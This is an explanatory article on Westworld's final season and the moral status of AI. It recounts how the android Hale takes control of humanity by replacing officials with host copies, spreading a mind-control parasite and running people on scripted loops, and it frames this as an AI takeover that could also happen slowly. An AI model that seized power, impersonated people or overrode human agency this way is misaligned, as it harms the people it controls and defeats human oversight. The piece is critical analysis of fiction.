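# Westworld's Final Season: Androids Who Put Humans on Scripted Loops

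## What had happened in Westworld before its final season?

*Westworld* is an American science fiction television series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created for HBO. Its premise comes from a 1973 film by Michael Crichton about a theme park whose robots start to kill the visitors. The series ran for four seasons and 36 episodes between October 2016 and August 2022. Its androids go from serving people in a park to ruling them in their own cities.

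The fourth season's eight episodes aired from 26 June to 14 August 2022. It was the last season, because HBO cancelled the series that November. Warner Bros. Discovery's premiere announcement, *Emmy®-Winning HBO Original Drama Series WESTWORLD Returns June 26*, lists eight executive producers, including Nolan, Joy, Alison Schapker and J.J. Abrams, and describes the season as "a dark odyssey about the fate of sentient life on earth".

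In these episodes androids control people with a parasite and a signal from a tower. That makes the season a story of AI takeover, in which decisive power over the world passes from humans to AI systems. A takeover does not require a war or robots, and it could happen slowly, through control of money or infrastructure, as well as suddenly and by force.

### The park and its hosts

In the 2050s, a company called Delos owns and runs Westworld, one of its several parks on an island in the South China Sea. The park has an American frontier theme and is populated by androids called hosts. Visitors, called guests, pay $40,000 a day. The narrative designer Emily Short observes in *These Violent Delights* (2016) that guests come mainly to misbehave by sleeping with hosts, assaulting them and killing them. The hosts' programming stops them from killing guests, though not from killing one another,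 and according to SF Encyclopedia's *Westworld* it also prevents them from successfully resisting rape.

Writers on the Delos staff supply the narratives, the storylines that give each host a role, a past and a loop. A loop is a routine that the host repeats without knowing that anyone scripted it. Dolores Abernathy, a rancher's daughter, has a simple loop. In the first episode she says goodbye to her father, goes into the town of Sweetwater for supplies, meets a gunslinger named Teddy and takes him home, where bandits have attacked her parents. A guest then kills Teddy and drags her away. Soon afterwards she starts her usual day again, with no memory of any of it.

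Hosts can improvise a little within their loops when a guest does something unexpected, Short writes, but they eventually return to the same track. She likens this to branch-and-bottleneck storytelling in games, where a plot splits and later narrows to a fixed point. In her example, a bandit comes to town and either is shot or steals a safe. If he steals the safe, he falls out with other bandits and still ends up dead. Some narratives can also repair themselves, because it matters little which character fills a given part. Short is unimpressed by the series as a picture of real AI, however, because the hosts seem to run largely on hand-written code, with structured scripts and layers of memory, whereas the impressive AI results of 2016 came from processing very large datasets.

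All of this depends on the hosts forgetting. Delos staff take damaged hosts to laboratories deep underground, rebuild them and edit their memories, then send them back to the surface to play their roles as if for the first time. Short doubts the economics, since an average guest must do millions of dollars' worth of damage that someone has to repair. A host's mind sits in its control unit, or pearl, a removable core in the head. According to the fan-run Westworld Wiki, the pearl holds both the host's program and its memories, and staff wipe the memories and restore the original code after each narrative cycle. A mind can move to a new body with its pearl, and anyone with the right equipment can copy it, since it is stored as data. Much of the later plot, including Hale's existence, depends on minds being moved and copied.

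### The phrases that return in season four

Staff also direct hosts with spoken commands. Sarner notes in *All the Robot Commands Used in 'Westworld'* that these sound like conversation until a robot shuts down mid-sentence. In one scene, Dolores wakes in a laboratory in a panic, believing she is still in the storyline where a guest has raped her and Teddy has died. A staff member says "Cognition only, no emotional affect", and her panicked breathing stops at once.

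"Freeze all motor functions" is the most important command for season four. According to Westworld Wiki's *Voice Command*, this phrase or the variant "cease all motor functions" puts a host into Pause Mode. The host stays paused until someone releases it, for instance by saying "carry on". Other phrases put a host to sleep or into Analysis Mode, in which it complies with its questioner but does not start any action or conversation on its own.

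"Doesn't look like anything to me" is a host's stock reply to evidence that it lives in a game. Hosts cannot understand this fact, so they fail to take in anything that would reveal it. In the first episode, Dolores's father finds a photograph of Times Square that a guest has dropped. Dolores looks at it and gives the stock reply, but her father, whose program has begun to falter, cannot let it go and breaks down. SF Encyclopedia describes a related reaction: when a guest mentions the outside world, the hosts within earshot stiffen and repeat their roles by rote. Unlike a freeze command, which someone must speak and which lasts until another phrase lifts it, the block on perception works with nobody present. It also keeps hosts from looking for the person who gives the commands. HBO used the line as the title of the season four trailer.

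### The people and hosts who matter later

Five characters carry the story from the park into the final season:

- Dolores, the oldest host still working in the park, leads the revolt and later supplies the mind that Hale starts from.
- Maeve Millay, the host who plays the madam of Sweetwater's saloon, learns to control other hosts, and much of what she does is for a daughter she had only in an earlier narrative.
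- Bernard Lowe, the park's head of programming, discovers that he is a host in the likeness of Arnold Weber, the dead co-founder of the park.
- William, a Delos board member who has been visiting for thirty years, is the guest who drags Dolores away in the first episode.
- Caleb Nichols, a human army veteran on poorly paid construction jobs, meets Dolores in season three and joins her revolution.

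### From the revolt to the Sublime

The revolt begins when Robert Ford, the park's surviving founder, adds an update called the reveries, which gives hosts glimpses of earlier lives that the staff had overwritten. Dolores and Maeve start to remember. A subtle early sign of the change comes at the end of the first episode, when Dolores swats a fly on her neck. Hosts do not normally react even to flies crawling over their faces, and she has assured her examiners that she would never hurt a living thing. (Flies return in season four as carriers of the parasite.) At the end of the first season, Dolores shoots Ford dead in front of a crowd of guests and investors, and the hosts who follow her then massacre the guests.

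How freely Dolores acted is open to dispute. Ford had arranged the uprising as his last narrative, including his own death, but the series presents Dolores's decision to shoot him as her free choice. Short finds that unconvincing, because Dolores proves she is a person by shooting people in a way her creators had set up for her, and so asserts herself "in their terms, not her own". Short would rather have seen what Dolores did once she could draw her own boundaries.

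In season two, Dolores and Bernard reach the Forge, a data bank where Delos has been keeping secret records of its guests. The company wanted to sell a kind of immortality by running human minds in host bodies, which required a working model of each person. The program in charge of the Forge tells them that human minds are deceptively simple to write as code. This prepares for season four by establishing that, within the story, a short script can describe a human.

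The Forge also controls the Door, a gateway through which hosts can leave their bodies and upload their minds to the Sublime, a virtual world that humans cannot enter. Delos staff try to stop them by sending in a reprogrammed host whose malicious code makes the others attack each other. Maeve holds the attackers still long enough for her daughter and some other hosts to get through. Dolores stays out because she sees the Sublime as another false reality designed to control hosts, but she transmits it by satellite to a secret location beyond Delos's reach. By season four, its data is stored in a server farm at the Hoover Dam.

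Dolores makes that transmission in a body that looks exactly like that of Charlotte Hale, the human executive director of the Delos board. Bernard had killed Dolores in the Forge to stop her from destroying the guests' records, but he changed his mind after Hale murdered one of his colleagues to keep the project quiet. He put Dolores's control unit into that new body. Dolores then killed the human Hale, took her place among the evacuees and left the island with several other hosts' control units, including Bernard's.

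### Rehoboam

In 2053, Dolores finds that people on the mainland have little more control over their lives than hosts had in the park. The cause is Rehoboam, an AI system at the technology company Incite, which the trillionaire Engerraund Serac controls from hiding. After seeing a nuclear explosion destroy Paris as teenagers, Serac and his brother set out to build a machine to keep humanity from destroying itself. Rehoboam gathers private data on everyone, predicts how each life will go, and steers people by opening or closing opportunities. Caleb cannot find better work because Rehoboam has predicted that he will kill himself within ten years, which makes him a bad investment. Serac sent people the system marked as dangerous, called outliers in season three, to re-education centres. The treatment worked on about one in ten, and he put the rest into frozen sleep. Season four uses "outliers"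 for humans who have broken free of the hosts' conditioning. Nolan had used the idea of a machine that predicts individuals from statistics before, and The A.V. Club called it "more or less a direct lift" from his earlier series *Person of Interest*.

This may already have been an AI takeover. In the last episode of the season, Maeve discovers that Serac, who has seemed to be in charge for most of it, has been speaking for Rehoboam, which feeds him his words through a hidden earpiece. On that evidence, a machine held decisive power well before Hale did, and hardly anyone knew. The case is weaker than Hale's in one respect, because Rehoboam ruled through a man who believed in it and obeyed willingly, and who might have stopped.

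Dolores brings the system down in two steps. First, one of her allies sends everyone on Earth the file Rehoboam keeps on them, including its forecast of how their life will turn out, and riots follow. Serac then captures Dolores and has her memories erased, but she has already passed control of Rehoboam to Caleb, who orders it to delete itself. Maeve had been hunting Dolores for Serac because he promised to reunite her with her daughter in the Sublime, but she changes sides in time to save Caleb. Bernard concludes that Rehoboam had only been delaying the collapse of society, and he enters the Sublime to look for a way to rebuild. Nolan said after the finale that this version of Dolores was gone. Evan Rachel Wood, who plays her, returns in season four as Christina, a writer of narratives who turns out to be another version of Dolores.

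### How Hale became an enemy of humanity

Dolores's allies against Serac were mostly copies of herself. After rebuilding her own body on the mainland, she put copies of her mind into several other bodies. One of these looked like Charlotte Hale, and from here on "Hale" means that host. Dolores ordered her to pose as the dead director and keep control of Delos.

The strain of impersonating Hale wears on the host, and Dolores finds injuries on her body from it. The human Hale also left behind a former husband, Jake, and a young son, Nathan, for whom she had recorded a message and a song during the revolt. The host at first studies the recording to play the mother better. She forgets to pick Nathan up from school, then remembers, and comes to care about him and Jake as if they were her own family. When Serac works out that she is a host, she races home to get them away, but his men blow up the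 car. Jake and Nathan die, and the host survives, badly burned.

The loss turns her against humanity and against Dolores, whom she accuses of leaving her copies to die. In the season three finale, Dolores's body shuts down, and a hologram of Hale appears to remind her that Delos can still control it. So the host who will rule the world has Dolores's mind and memories up to the moment of copying, but also a grief Dolores never had and no remaining loyalty to her.

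By the end of season three, Hale has what she needs for her own campaign. In a scene after the closing credits, William arrives at a Delos facility in Dubai, intending to destroy every remaining host. He finds Hale there with a host copy of himself. The copy cuts his throat, and hundreds of host-making machines start up. William survives, but Hale keeps him prisoner in cold storage while the copy acts as her enforcer. Season four opens seven years later, in 2060, with Rehoboam gone and Hale taking its place.

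## How do the hosts take control of humanity, and how does the control work?

Hale's takeover begins when most people think the machines have lost. By 2060, the robots that once did ordinary jobs are scrap, and Caleb is back in construction work in California, where he lives with his wife, Uwade, and their seven-year-old daughter, Frankie. Hale secretly replaces officials with host copies instead of starting another open war. The copies protect a new park, which she uses to infect people with a parasite that makes them obey a sound. Full control takes her another 23 years, most of which the season skips.

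### Replacing officials

The first episode, "The Auguries", shows the parasite's effects before the series explains it. Host William wants the Hoover Dam, where a cartel runs the server farm that holds the Sublime. Hugo Mora, the son of one of the cartel's heads, refuses to sell, and William replies that Hugo will give the dam away for free the next day. That evening Hugo finds his dressing room full of flies. According to Westworld Wiki's *The Auguries*, he wakes on the floor the next morning, goes to the office, stabs his father in the throat and kills the other partners. He then brings the deed to William at the top of the dam and asks whether his work is done. William says he can rest now, and Hugo cuts his own throat.

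The second episode, "Well Enough Alone", shows the political side of the plan. Ken Whitney, a senator from California, refuses to support a bill that Delos wants, so William has him killed and replaced with a host copy. According to Westworld Wiki's *Well Enough Alone*, Maeve later searches the copy's memory and learns of 249 other hosts acting as "emissaries of the New World Order".

The Vice President of the United States then visits William's golf course to object to a Delos park on American soil. The old parks were offshore, where Washington could more easily ignore what happened in them. William hits him with a golf club. Gizmodo's *On Westworld, Hale’s Plan Is Much More Sinister Than We Thought* notes that the vice president reappears later in the episode and approves everything Delos is doing, so he is evidently a host by then.

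Jim Navarro, a Justice Department official who has been trying to question William, changes his mind too. He appears to have been infected, though Gizmodo assumes that he is another copy. Hale ends his scene by letting a fly crawl under his eyelid, which would be pointless if she meant to replace him, and Looper's *The Ending Of Westworld Season 4 Episode 2 Explained* counts him among the infected.

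Before she releases the fly, Hale tells Navarro that it "wouldn't be practical" to replace all humans one at a time, and that she has plans for them. Each replacement requires a new body, a convincing copy of the person and a death that nobody notices. A few hundred hosts in the right posts can keep a government from interfering with Delos, but to control the lives of billions of people she needs something that spreads.

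She tests the method on the senator's wife, Anastasia, whom she spares for this purpose and calls livestock. Maeve and Caleb find Anastasia in the stables, where she has been butchering her horses but does not remember doing it. She gives them an invitation from an "old friend" that leads them to the new park, then attacks Caleb with a knife until Maeve shoots her. Gizmodo considers the experiment only a partial success because it broke Anastasia's mind.

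### The park, the flies and the laboratory

The new park, the Golden Age, recreates 1920s Chicago. It opens at the end of the second episode, and in the third, "Années Folles", Maeve and Caleb find a secret laboratory underneath it. TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Explores a Dangerous New Park & Bernard Sees the Future (RECAP)* describes faceless hosts infecting fly larvae there. The flies in one glass case throw themselves against the side nearest Caleb.

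In another room, a bank of monitors shows human captives in cells. A series of notes plays, and the captives pick up guns and shoot themselves. Westworld Wiki's *Années Folles* adds that the captives have to complete puzzles first, and that Maeve can hear a noise in the laboratory that Caleb cannot. Hale later tells Caleb that these deaths were just her "ironing out the kinks". Making the captives shoot themselves makes sense as a test, because someone who obeys that command will presumably obey any other.

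Caleb thinks one of the captives is Frankie, and Maeve forces the lock so that he can reach her. The girl is a host built as bait, and the real Frankie has escaped with her mother. The host pins Caleb's arms, her face opens, and flies swarm into his mouth, nose and ears.

In the fourth episode, "Generation Loss", Hale explains the purpose of the park to Caleb when he regains consciousness. Everyone who visits will carry the parasite home, and she calls the opening the super-spreader event of the century. When Caleb speaks of carriers, she replies that she prefers the term "host". Lisa Joy, the series' co-creator, told TheWrap that a park is "the ultimate place to start a plague from", because its visitors come from all over the world. It is less clear how returning visitors infect other people, since the parasite could pass directly from person to person or through more flies. Joy used both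 "parasite" and "virus" in that interview, and some summaries prefer "virus", but Hale calls it a "parasite".

### Why children obeyed and adults resisted

The season follows Caleb's infection more closely than any other adult's. While the transmitter in the laboratory is running, he can barely stand. Maeve turns her hearing down to zero and pushes the machine to full power, which hurts every other host nearby and shatters the glass around them. Once the transmitter is knocked out, Caleb can immediately take Hale hostage with a glass shard. The machine then starts up again, and each set of chimes affects him more than the last. During the escape, he picks up a machine gun and points it at Maeve.

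Westworld Wiki's *Generation Loss* recounts that Caleb ties Hale to a chair in a control shed near the edge of the park and radios his friends for help. The chimes sound again. Hale tells him that his will now belongs to her and orders him to aim at Maeve, who is outside fighting the host William. Caleb aims, gets a clear shot, and shoots William instead. When Hale demands to know how he disobeyed, he says that he has something she doesn't, but William shoots Maeve before Caleb can finish. Maeve sets off explosives that bury her and William. The men who arrive at the shed turn out to be Hale's, and they shoot Caleb dead.

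The viewer learns this along with a host copy of Caleb, the 278th that Hale has made, who has been reliving the real Caleb's last hours as part of a test. She tells him that he died 23 years ago and that she has since won. The parasite worked on adults, but there was always some resistance, because human brains at a certain age "become more rigid, difficult to change", in a line The Escapist quotes from the episode. In children it grew "in perfect symbiosis with their minds", so she had to wait for infected children to grow up. A child who was Frankie's age when the park opened would be thirty by the time the copy hears this. Joy called that timeline "still incredibly fast" for a biological or political takeover.

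Hale's account seems to conflict with the earlier episodes, in which adults obey orders to kill their families and themselves. One possible explanation is that she needed those adults only briefly. Hugo had to function for one morning, and the captives for a few minutes. Anastasia lasted somewhat longer and lost her mind. A world that runs on controlled people needs them to hold jobs and raise families for decades without breaking down, and by Hale's account only those infected as children could do that.

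The same episode hints at how a child might have caught it. Maya, Christina's roommate, has a recurring nightmare about a family picnic. Flies settle on the food, then attack her parents, who scream and thrash and go completely still before the flies come for her. TheWrap's interviewer took this as a sign that she belongs to the infected generation. But the finale reveals that Christina's own program created Maya, so the dream cannot be a simple memory, though it does fit the history that Hale describes.

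### Tower, tone and command

The copy of Caleb runs out of the building into a crowded New York street and bumps into a man. Then the man and the hundreds of people around them stop moving. Hale is standing behind Caleb with one finger raised. Out in the bay, where the Statue of Liberty should be, Caleb sees a white tower built around a much larger version of the device from the park. Hale's men put a bag over his head and drag him off. Hale lowers her finger, the tower chimes, and everyone carries on as if nothing had happened.

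That scene depends on both the infection and the signal. The parasite makes a person receptive, and the tower's tones, which many smaller transmitters relay around the city, act on the parasite. The fifth episode, "Zhuangzi", shows the effect of the signal without the infection when a group of human rebels enters the city with Stubbs, a host on their side. SlashFilm's *Westworld Season 4, Episode 5 Explores The Nature Of Reality* describes how Stubbs hears a low-pitched sound and warns the others, who ignore him. The infected people around them freeze and then turn to attack, while the rebels keep control of their bodies.

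Some summaries describe the signal as partly radio, but Hale describes it as sound. In a speech that Disquiet's *God's Music* transcribes, she says humans are "so bound by what they can hear" and will never understand what lies below that threshold. She says that one frequency caused joy and harmony, and that beneath it came chaos, in which human bodies shut down. Nobody in the scene tests her claim, and it does not explain how a tone could carry an order as specific as "pick up the gun".

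Hale gives humans orders through gestures and her voice. When she shouts "chair!" in the street, three people form a seat for her with their bodies. Host William is clumsier and has to use a phone app to turn passers-by against the rebels.

Hugo Mora's case fits this arrangement less well. In Westworld Wiki's scene-by-scene account, nobody plays him a tone or tells him what to do after the flies reach him, yet he carries out a plan with several steps the next day. Either Hale had some other way to instruct him or the writers had not yet settled the rules.

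For most of the day, however, no host is giving orders. People go to work, eat out and come home in what The Independent's *Westworld season 4 episode 5 recap* calls "pre-scripted loops", which are meant to keep them too busy to question their lives. A host's direct command interrupts the loop, and people resume it when the host releases them. New York's loops come largely from Christina.

### Christina's job and the story of Peter Myers

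Christina works at Olympiad Entertainment, in the building that Caleb's copy runs out of. She believes she writes background characters for an unnamed video game that is still in testing. She dictates in a glass booth, and a digital picture of the character forms on the glass as she talks. In the first episode, she begins a story about a girl who lives with her father and dreams of adventure and romance. Her manager, Emmett, interrupts and tells her to stop pitching "saccharine stories", because people want sex, danger and tragedy. He praises a story she wrote a couple of months earlier, in which a man loses everything, drinks and stalks a girl, and everyone dies.

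By then the man in that story, Peter Myers, has already been phoning her. He says in a voicemail that her game is ruining his life. He calls again while she is on a date and says that the doctors think he is crazy, but he knows that she is real, just as the tower is real.

He catches up with her that night outside her building. He has lost his job and his wife. He used to blame the tower but now blames her, because everyone in the city does what she wants. "I need for the ending to be different," he tells her (Doux Reviews, 2022). Christina insists she has nothing to do with it. He attacks her with a knife and cuts her arm before a stranger, who later proves to be Teddy, pulls him away. The next morning he phones her from the roof across the street. He asks whether what he is about to do is his own choice or another thing she wrote, and then he jumps.

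In the second episode, Christina searches Olympiad's archive and finds her story about a man named Peter, who loses everything, becomes obsessed with a woman and kills himself. Because Peter's own life matches the story, it is difficult to say how far he had broken free. He knows about the tower, which people under control cannot see, and he has worked out that somebody is writing his life. But his pursuit of a woman and the death he begs Christina to prevent were already in the script. He seems to have understood his situation almost completely without gaining the power to leave it, and the series never answers the question he asks on the roof.

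Peter's obituary mentions a large donation to the Hope Center for Mental Health in New Jersey. Christina goes there and finds the building abandoned, with drawings of the tower inside and a plaque dedicating a wing to Peter many years before he first called her. Looper takes the plaque to mean that he died long ago. Perhaps Olympiad had used the same narrative before with a different man as Peter, just as the park used to recast its roles. The drawings suggest that other people had seen the tower and ended up as psychiatric patients.

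Christina discovers the scale of her work in the fifth episode. Teddy points out two women sitting side by side, ignoring each other, and asks her to make their story happier. She thinks of a happier version, and the women start to chat. He then asks her to spoil it, and one of the women storms off.

Back at Olympiad, Emmett begins to threaten her. She says "stop", and he freezes. She then steers him by narrating his actions, as in "Emmett backed away." In a back room she finds a large map of the city and asks to see the game instead, but the map does not change. When she calls up her narratives, a dot appears for each person she has written, and the dots fill the city.

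### What the control can do, and what stays vague

The hosts control more than people's movements. Hale keeps a street pianist playing until, according to TVLine's *Westworld Recap*, he leaves bits of his fingers on the keys, while dozens of pedestrians waltz around her. People evidently keep following an order through pain, even when doing so injures them.

Hosts can also change what people believe. The fifth episode opens with host William at dinner with a couple who do not know his name but believe he is an old friend because he ordered them to. The husband boasts that he had a little help from his family but rose through hard work. Gizmodo Australia notes that William tells him this is false too, because the husband's life is not his own.

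The conditioning also affects perception, so millions of people do not see the tower even though it stands in plain view. In the fourth episode, Christina paints it while sleep-deprived and asks Maya whether it looks like anything to her. Maya changes the subject but shudders at the picture on her way out, which suggests that she recognizes something about the tower, even if she cannot or will not say what.

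How much people feel while a host controls them is uncertain. William tells the couple that he can do whatever he likes and that they "won't remember a thing, like flesh closing around a splinter". When he leaves the room, they sit motionless until he comes back, smiling but with what SlashFilm describes as "abject horror in their eyes". This suggests that a person can be fully aware while following an order and forget it afterwards. Hale, however, tells Caleb that the parasite will release him from the burden of consciousness. She may believe it, but she has an obvious interest in describing her rule as a relief to the people under it.

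The least explained part of the mechanism is how Christina's stories control other people's behaviour. Hale speaks and William uses his phone, but Christina only has to think, which Gizmodo Australia found hard to accept even in a story with mind-control flies. The last two episodes partly explain this by revealing that Christina is a program without a body, so she may be connected to the system directly. But the season never explains how one tone, sounding across the whole city, could give each person a different life, with the right job, marriage and breakdown, over months or years.

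Christina's lack of a body also makes Peter's story stranger. Doux Reviews noticed at the time that a homeless man in the second episode does not seem to see her standing in front of him. This makes sense if the people of New York cannot see her, as is the case. But Peter talks to her, grabs her and cuts her arm. The fight may have taken place inside the simulation where she lives, in which case it is unclear how much of it happened to the Peter who died in the real street.

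The Escapist's review suggests a less literal reading of the control by connecting the parasite with *Inception*, a film by Jonathan Nolan's brother Christopher in which a character calls an idea the most resilient parasite. Hale's victims would then stand for people who have grown up inside a story and cannot imagine another one. This reading fits the children and Peter's plea for a new ending well. It does not explain the practical rules of the control, which matter to the plot because the rebels' chances depend on what the tower can do.

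The extent of Hale's territory is unclear for most of the season. Gizmodo Australia estimates that she has infected about 99 per cent of humans. She tells Caleb that she controls his world, and The Independent notes that "Zhuangzi" describes the rebels as the last free humans, which suggests a domain much larger than New York. Christina's influence extends across the river, since a crowd at the Hope Center disperses when she whispers "just go away". When TheWrap asked whether Hale had taken the city or the globe, Joy avoided the question and promised that viewers would soon see "the full depth of Hale's control". The finale suggests that Hale controls the whole world, because violence breaks out worldwide after the tower is lost, but the season shows how the system works day to day only in and around New York.

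## What does the human city copy from the park, and what is the reversal meant to show?

Hale's New York resembles the old park because the writers wanted to put humans through what the hosts had gone through. Joy told TheWrap that "we've just turned New York City into a park" and that they used the season's hidden time jump to "take away a human being's sense of agency", as earlier seasons had done with the robots. Viewers, like Caleb, think his escape from the Golden Age is happening in the present. Many had made the same kind of mistake in season one, which also cut between different years without announcing it.

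The writers left a clue to this early in the season, when a passer-by in New York remarks that a companion has never been there before. Joy confirmed that the two, who sound like tourists making small talk, are hosts visiting the humans.

### From the park to the city

The tower takes the place of the photograph of Times Square that Dolores failed to recognise, and Christina's question to Maya about her painting echoes the hosts' stock reply, "Doesn't look like anything to me". Tori Preston (2022), in Pajiba's *'Westworld' Recap*, thinks Christina's phrasing matters more than Maya's evasive answer. The block on perception is harsher in the city in one way, because it hides the machine that controls New Yorkers rather than a place thousands of miles away.

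When the block fails, other people think the person who sees clearly is crazy. Dolores's father broke down over the photograph, and the park's staff treated him as faulty. In "Zhuangzi", an outlier on a rooftop tells host William that she thought her ex-husband was crazy when he talked about the tower.

The hosts freeze humans for much the same reason that Delos technicians used to freeze hosts, which was to clear up a mess without the hosts noticing. Clementine, a host who works for Hale, calls William away from his dinner to a building where another host has killed many people. The police have already arrived, but SlashFilm notes that they are standing motionless in the middle of their investigation.

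The pianist with bleeding fingers stands in for the player piano in Sweetwater's saloon. That instrument plays itself from a punched paper roll, often a modern song in an old-fashioned arrangement, and the man in the street plays a frantic version of Lou Reed's "Perfect Day". Unlike the machine, he can't repeat a song all day without getting hurt. Disquiet also connects him with the opening credits, where skeletal robot fingers play a piano. *Humans, machines and the screen of the anthropocene* points out that the credits also set a piano string beside the sinew in a horse's leg. Some of the dancers around the pianist collapse from exhaustion, which The Escapist's *In ‘Zhuangzi,’ Westworld Questions the Nature of Our Reality* compares to *They Shoot Horses, Don't They?*, a 1969 film about starving contestants in a Depression-era dance marathon.

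Christina's map copies the large three-dimensional model of the terrain on which operators in the park's control room followed events. Unlike the operators, she doesn't know what she is looking at. She does the job of Lee Sizemore, the park's head writer, while living in a loop of her own. Preston lists the signs: she drops a lipstick for Teddy to pick up, much as Dolores used to drop a can, she keeps coming across the maze symbol from season one, and she wears blue. Post Apocalyptic Media's *Westworld Season 4 Episode 5 Review* compares Emmett's demand for blood and horror in his arguments with Christina to the pressure that Delos once put on Ford.

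Preston also explains that Hale needs a writer because the park had decades of storylines for hosts but none for humans. Hale reuses old material where it exists, and her Golden Age runs Westworld's plots under different names.

### Hosts on holiday

Host William's dinner repeats a scene from the first episode, in which the human William told Teddy that Teddy existed "to be the loser". Now William's host copy sits across from Jack, a rich New Yorker who tells a story about putting the mayor in his place. Jack says that some people lead and others follow, and that the mayor was wrong about which group he belonged to, and William then applies the same distinction to Jack.

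The killer in the building is another visitor, a two-year-old host named Hope who has won Hale's game of hunting outliers. "I won the game and all I got was more of this?" she complains, covered in blood. The Escapist likens her rampage to the human William's in season one, when he killed his way across the park in search of a deeper game.

Most hosts seem to enjoy the city more than Hope does. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Episode 5 Review*, they would rather stay and amuse themselves with humans than move on to the bodiless existence Hale has planned for them. The reviewer is not surprised, because the hosts' makers were hedonistic and violent.

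### The 278 copies of Caleb

Hale's tests on Caleb copy an experiment on James Delos, the company's founder, who died of an incurable disease. TV Insider's *A Refresher on ‘Fidelity’* describes the original procedure. Before Delos died, William recorded a conversation with him called the baseline interview. The company then put a copy of Delos's mind into a host body, and William repeated the interview with it. If the copy reproduced the conversation exactly, it had "fidelity", and immortality was possible. Over decades the company made 149 copies, and every one broke down. On his last visit, William told the copy that its son had died of an overdose and its daughter had killed herself, then left it in its chamber to go slowly mad.

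Hale has made 278 Calebs in 23 years, or about one a month. She apparently tests each copy by checking whether it behaves as the real Caleb did in his last hours, without a questionnaire. Delos wanted to live forever, but Hale wants to know how an infected man could disobey her, because more and more outliers are now doing the same. A faithful copy might be able to tell her, but the living Caleb would have been a better witness, and TV Insider reasonably asks why her men shot him.

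Her method is also much crueller than an interview. According to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Puts Aaron Paul(s) Through the Wringer in ‘Fidelity’ (RECAP)*, Caleb 278 has only a few painful days before his body fails, although much older technology kept a copy of Delos stable for a month. Hale may have built him to break down so the pain would make him talk. When he refuses, she threatens Frankie, who is alive and an outlier herself, and then lets him escape. He crawls through vents past the bodies of earlier Calebs who died on the same route, and uses another Caleb who is still alive to break a fall. On the roof he finds a radio, apologises to his daughter and tells her she is going to win.

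Hale has been standing behind him, hoping he would tell Frankie his secret. She snaps his neck, burns the other copies and starts on Caleb 279.

Gizmodo's *I only know what I tell me* argues that the plan makes little sense after a minute's thought. It is unclear whether Hale laid out the dead Calebs herself, and she could have simulated the escape with less time and effort. The test is wasteful as research, but it makes more sense if she partly wants to punish him. The A.V. Club's *A battle brews on Westworld* argues that her cruelty contradicts her interest in humankind, and that her focus is becoming as narrow as that of the people who first experimented on hosts.

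### Where the mirror fails

Caleb's copy does not belong clearly to either side of the reversal, because he has a man's memories in a host's body and a host built him. Hale is doing to him what Delos did to a human mind, but she is also killing one of her own kind.

Humans and hosts also came to their roles differently. The park's founders built Dolores, so she had no life before the park for a role to replace. People of Frankie's generation had parents, a home and several years of their own before the flies reached them. This difference matters less in some cases. Maeve loved a daughter before staff made her a saloon madam, and a child born under the tower may never have known anything else.

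The park and the city differ more sharply in how death works. Staff could return a dead host to the park, as WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018) recounts, but nobody can bring back Hope's victims, so each killing in the city is worse. But a host could die hundreds of times, and SF Encyclopedia notes that named hosts normally died in apparent pain to keep the guests happy. After Ford's update, some of them remembered their deaths.

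Delos ran the park to make money, and paying guests could return for as long as they liked. But Hale meant the city to be temporary, a place where hosts could get over their need for human company before they gave up their bodies.

Hale commands hosts as well as humans, whereas no technician at Delos could freeze a guest. Host William tells Hope that this world has no rules, not even one against punishing her, and has Clementine take her away. Post Apocalyptic Media concludes that the city clearly has unstated rules, and says that Hale has hosts' minds rewritten when a hunt goes badly. The human William killed hosts for thirty years as a paying customer, and Delos never punished him.

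Too many hosts are reluctant to leave the city, but Hale will not force them. When William asks why not, she replies, "Because that's what they would have done." So she understands that overriding another mind is wrong, but she applies the principle only to hosts.

### The argument by role reversal

The season invites viewers to apply Hale's principle to everyone. It is wrong for hosts to script a woman's life, hurt her for fun and make her forget. Guests and staff did the same things to hosts, which was also wrong if the two cases are alike in every way that matters. Joy's explanation was that "nothing beats empathy quite like literalism".

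The argument works well against the guests' easiest excuse, that the hosts would be repaired by morning and remember nothing. Jack and his wife won't remember their evening with host William either, and that makes the scene more horrible.

The reversal doesn't support revenge, because if the park was wrong, the city is wrong too. Few of Hale's victims can have been guests at the park, which charged $40,000 a day, and those she controls most completely were children when she infected them. Even Hale wants more than revenge. When William boasts that they have made their masters into what their masters made them, she says she had hoped for something higher than "turnabout is fair play".

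The argument does require the two cases to be alike. If hosts feel nothing, a guest who shot one only damaged Delos's property. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes pathocentrism, the view that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, as apparently the dominant theory. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports that most writers consider the ability to feel pain sufficient for moral status.

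Krug (2024) argues in *Westworld and Humans* that the series treats suffering, more than reason, as the mark of a person. Within the story, the evidence that hosts suffer is strong, but Delos wrote much of that suffering, since staff gave hosts tragic memories to make them more convincing. In season one, Dolores tells Bernard that grief has opened up rooms inside her that she has never explored. When he asks whether the staff wrote that for her, she says "In part" and explains that she adapted it from a scripted dialogue about love.

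A sceptic could say that such a speech involves no feeling. Florent Favard, in *The maze wasn't made for you*, discusses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. He notes that the first two seasons never mention the idea, although Ford and Arnold disagree about the underlying problem. Ford thinks that there is no threshold at which a mind becomes fully alive and that consciousness does not exist. Arnold believes in an inner journey whose end nobody can program.

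Reversing the roles cannot settle that dispute, because the pianist's bleeding fingers are evidence about him, not about hosts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) defends speculative fiction as a rigorous way to gain ethical knowledge about nonhuman minds, since it lets people work through an encounter before it happens. That defense is fair for the moral question. But the hosts of *Westworld* suffer because its writers decided that they do, and nobody can settle whether a real machine suffers by deciding that it does.

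The argument may not depend on pain, though. Jack is rich, pleased with himself and unaware that anything is wrong. If only suffering counted, his life would be hard to object to on the evenings when William stays away. The better objection is that someone else decides how he lives, which fits Joy's own word, "agency". *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the debate about sentience has obscured a more direct route to moral status for AI systems. It cites *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), in which Long and colleagues suggest that robust agency might be enough even without consciousness, though they call this the more controversial basis. On that view, the comparison could hold for a host that felt nothing but had aims of its own. Maeve, who gave up her escape from the park to look for her daughter, would qualify more easily than a bandit with only a few scripted lines.

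Favard recalls a television judge who reached a similar result without settling anything about consciousness. In a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the judge has to decide whether the android Data is Starfleet's property. She admits she does not know whether Data has a soul, or whether she does, and rules that he is free to choose.

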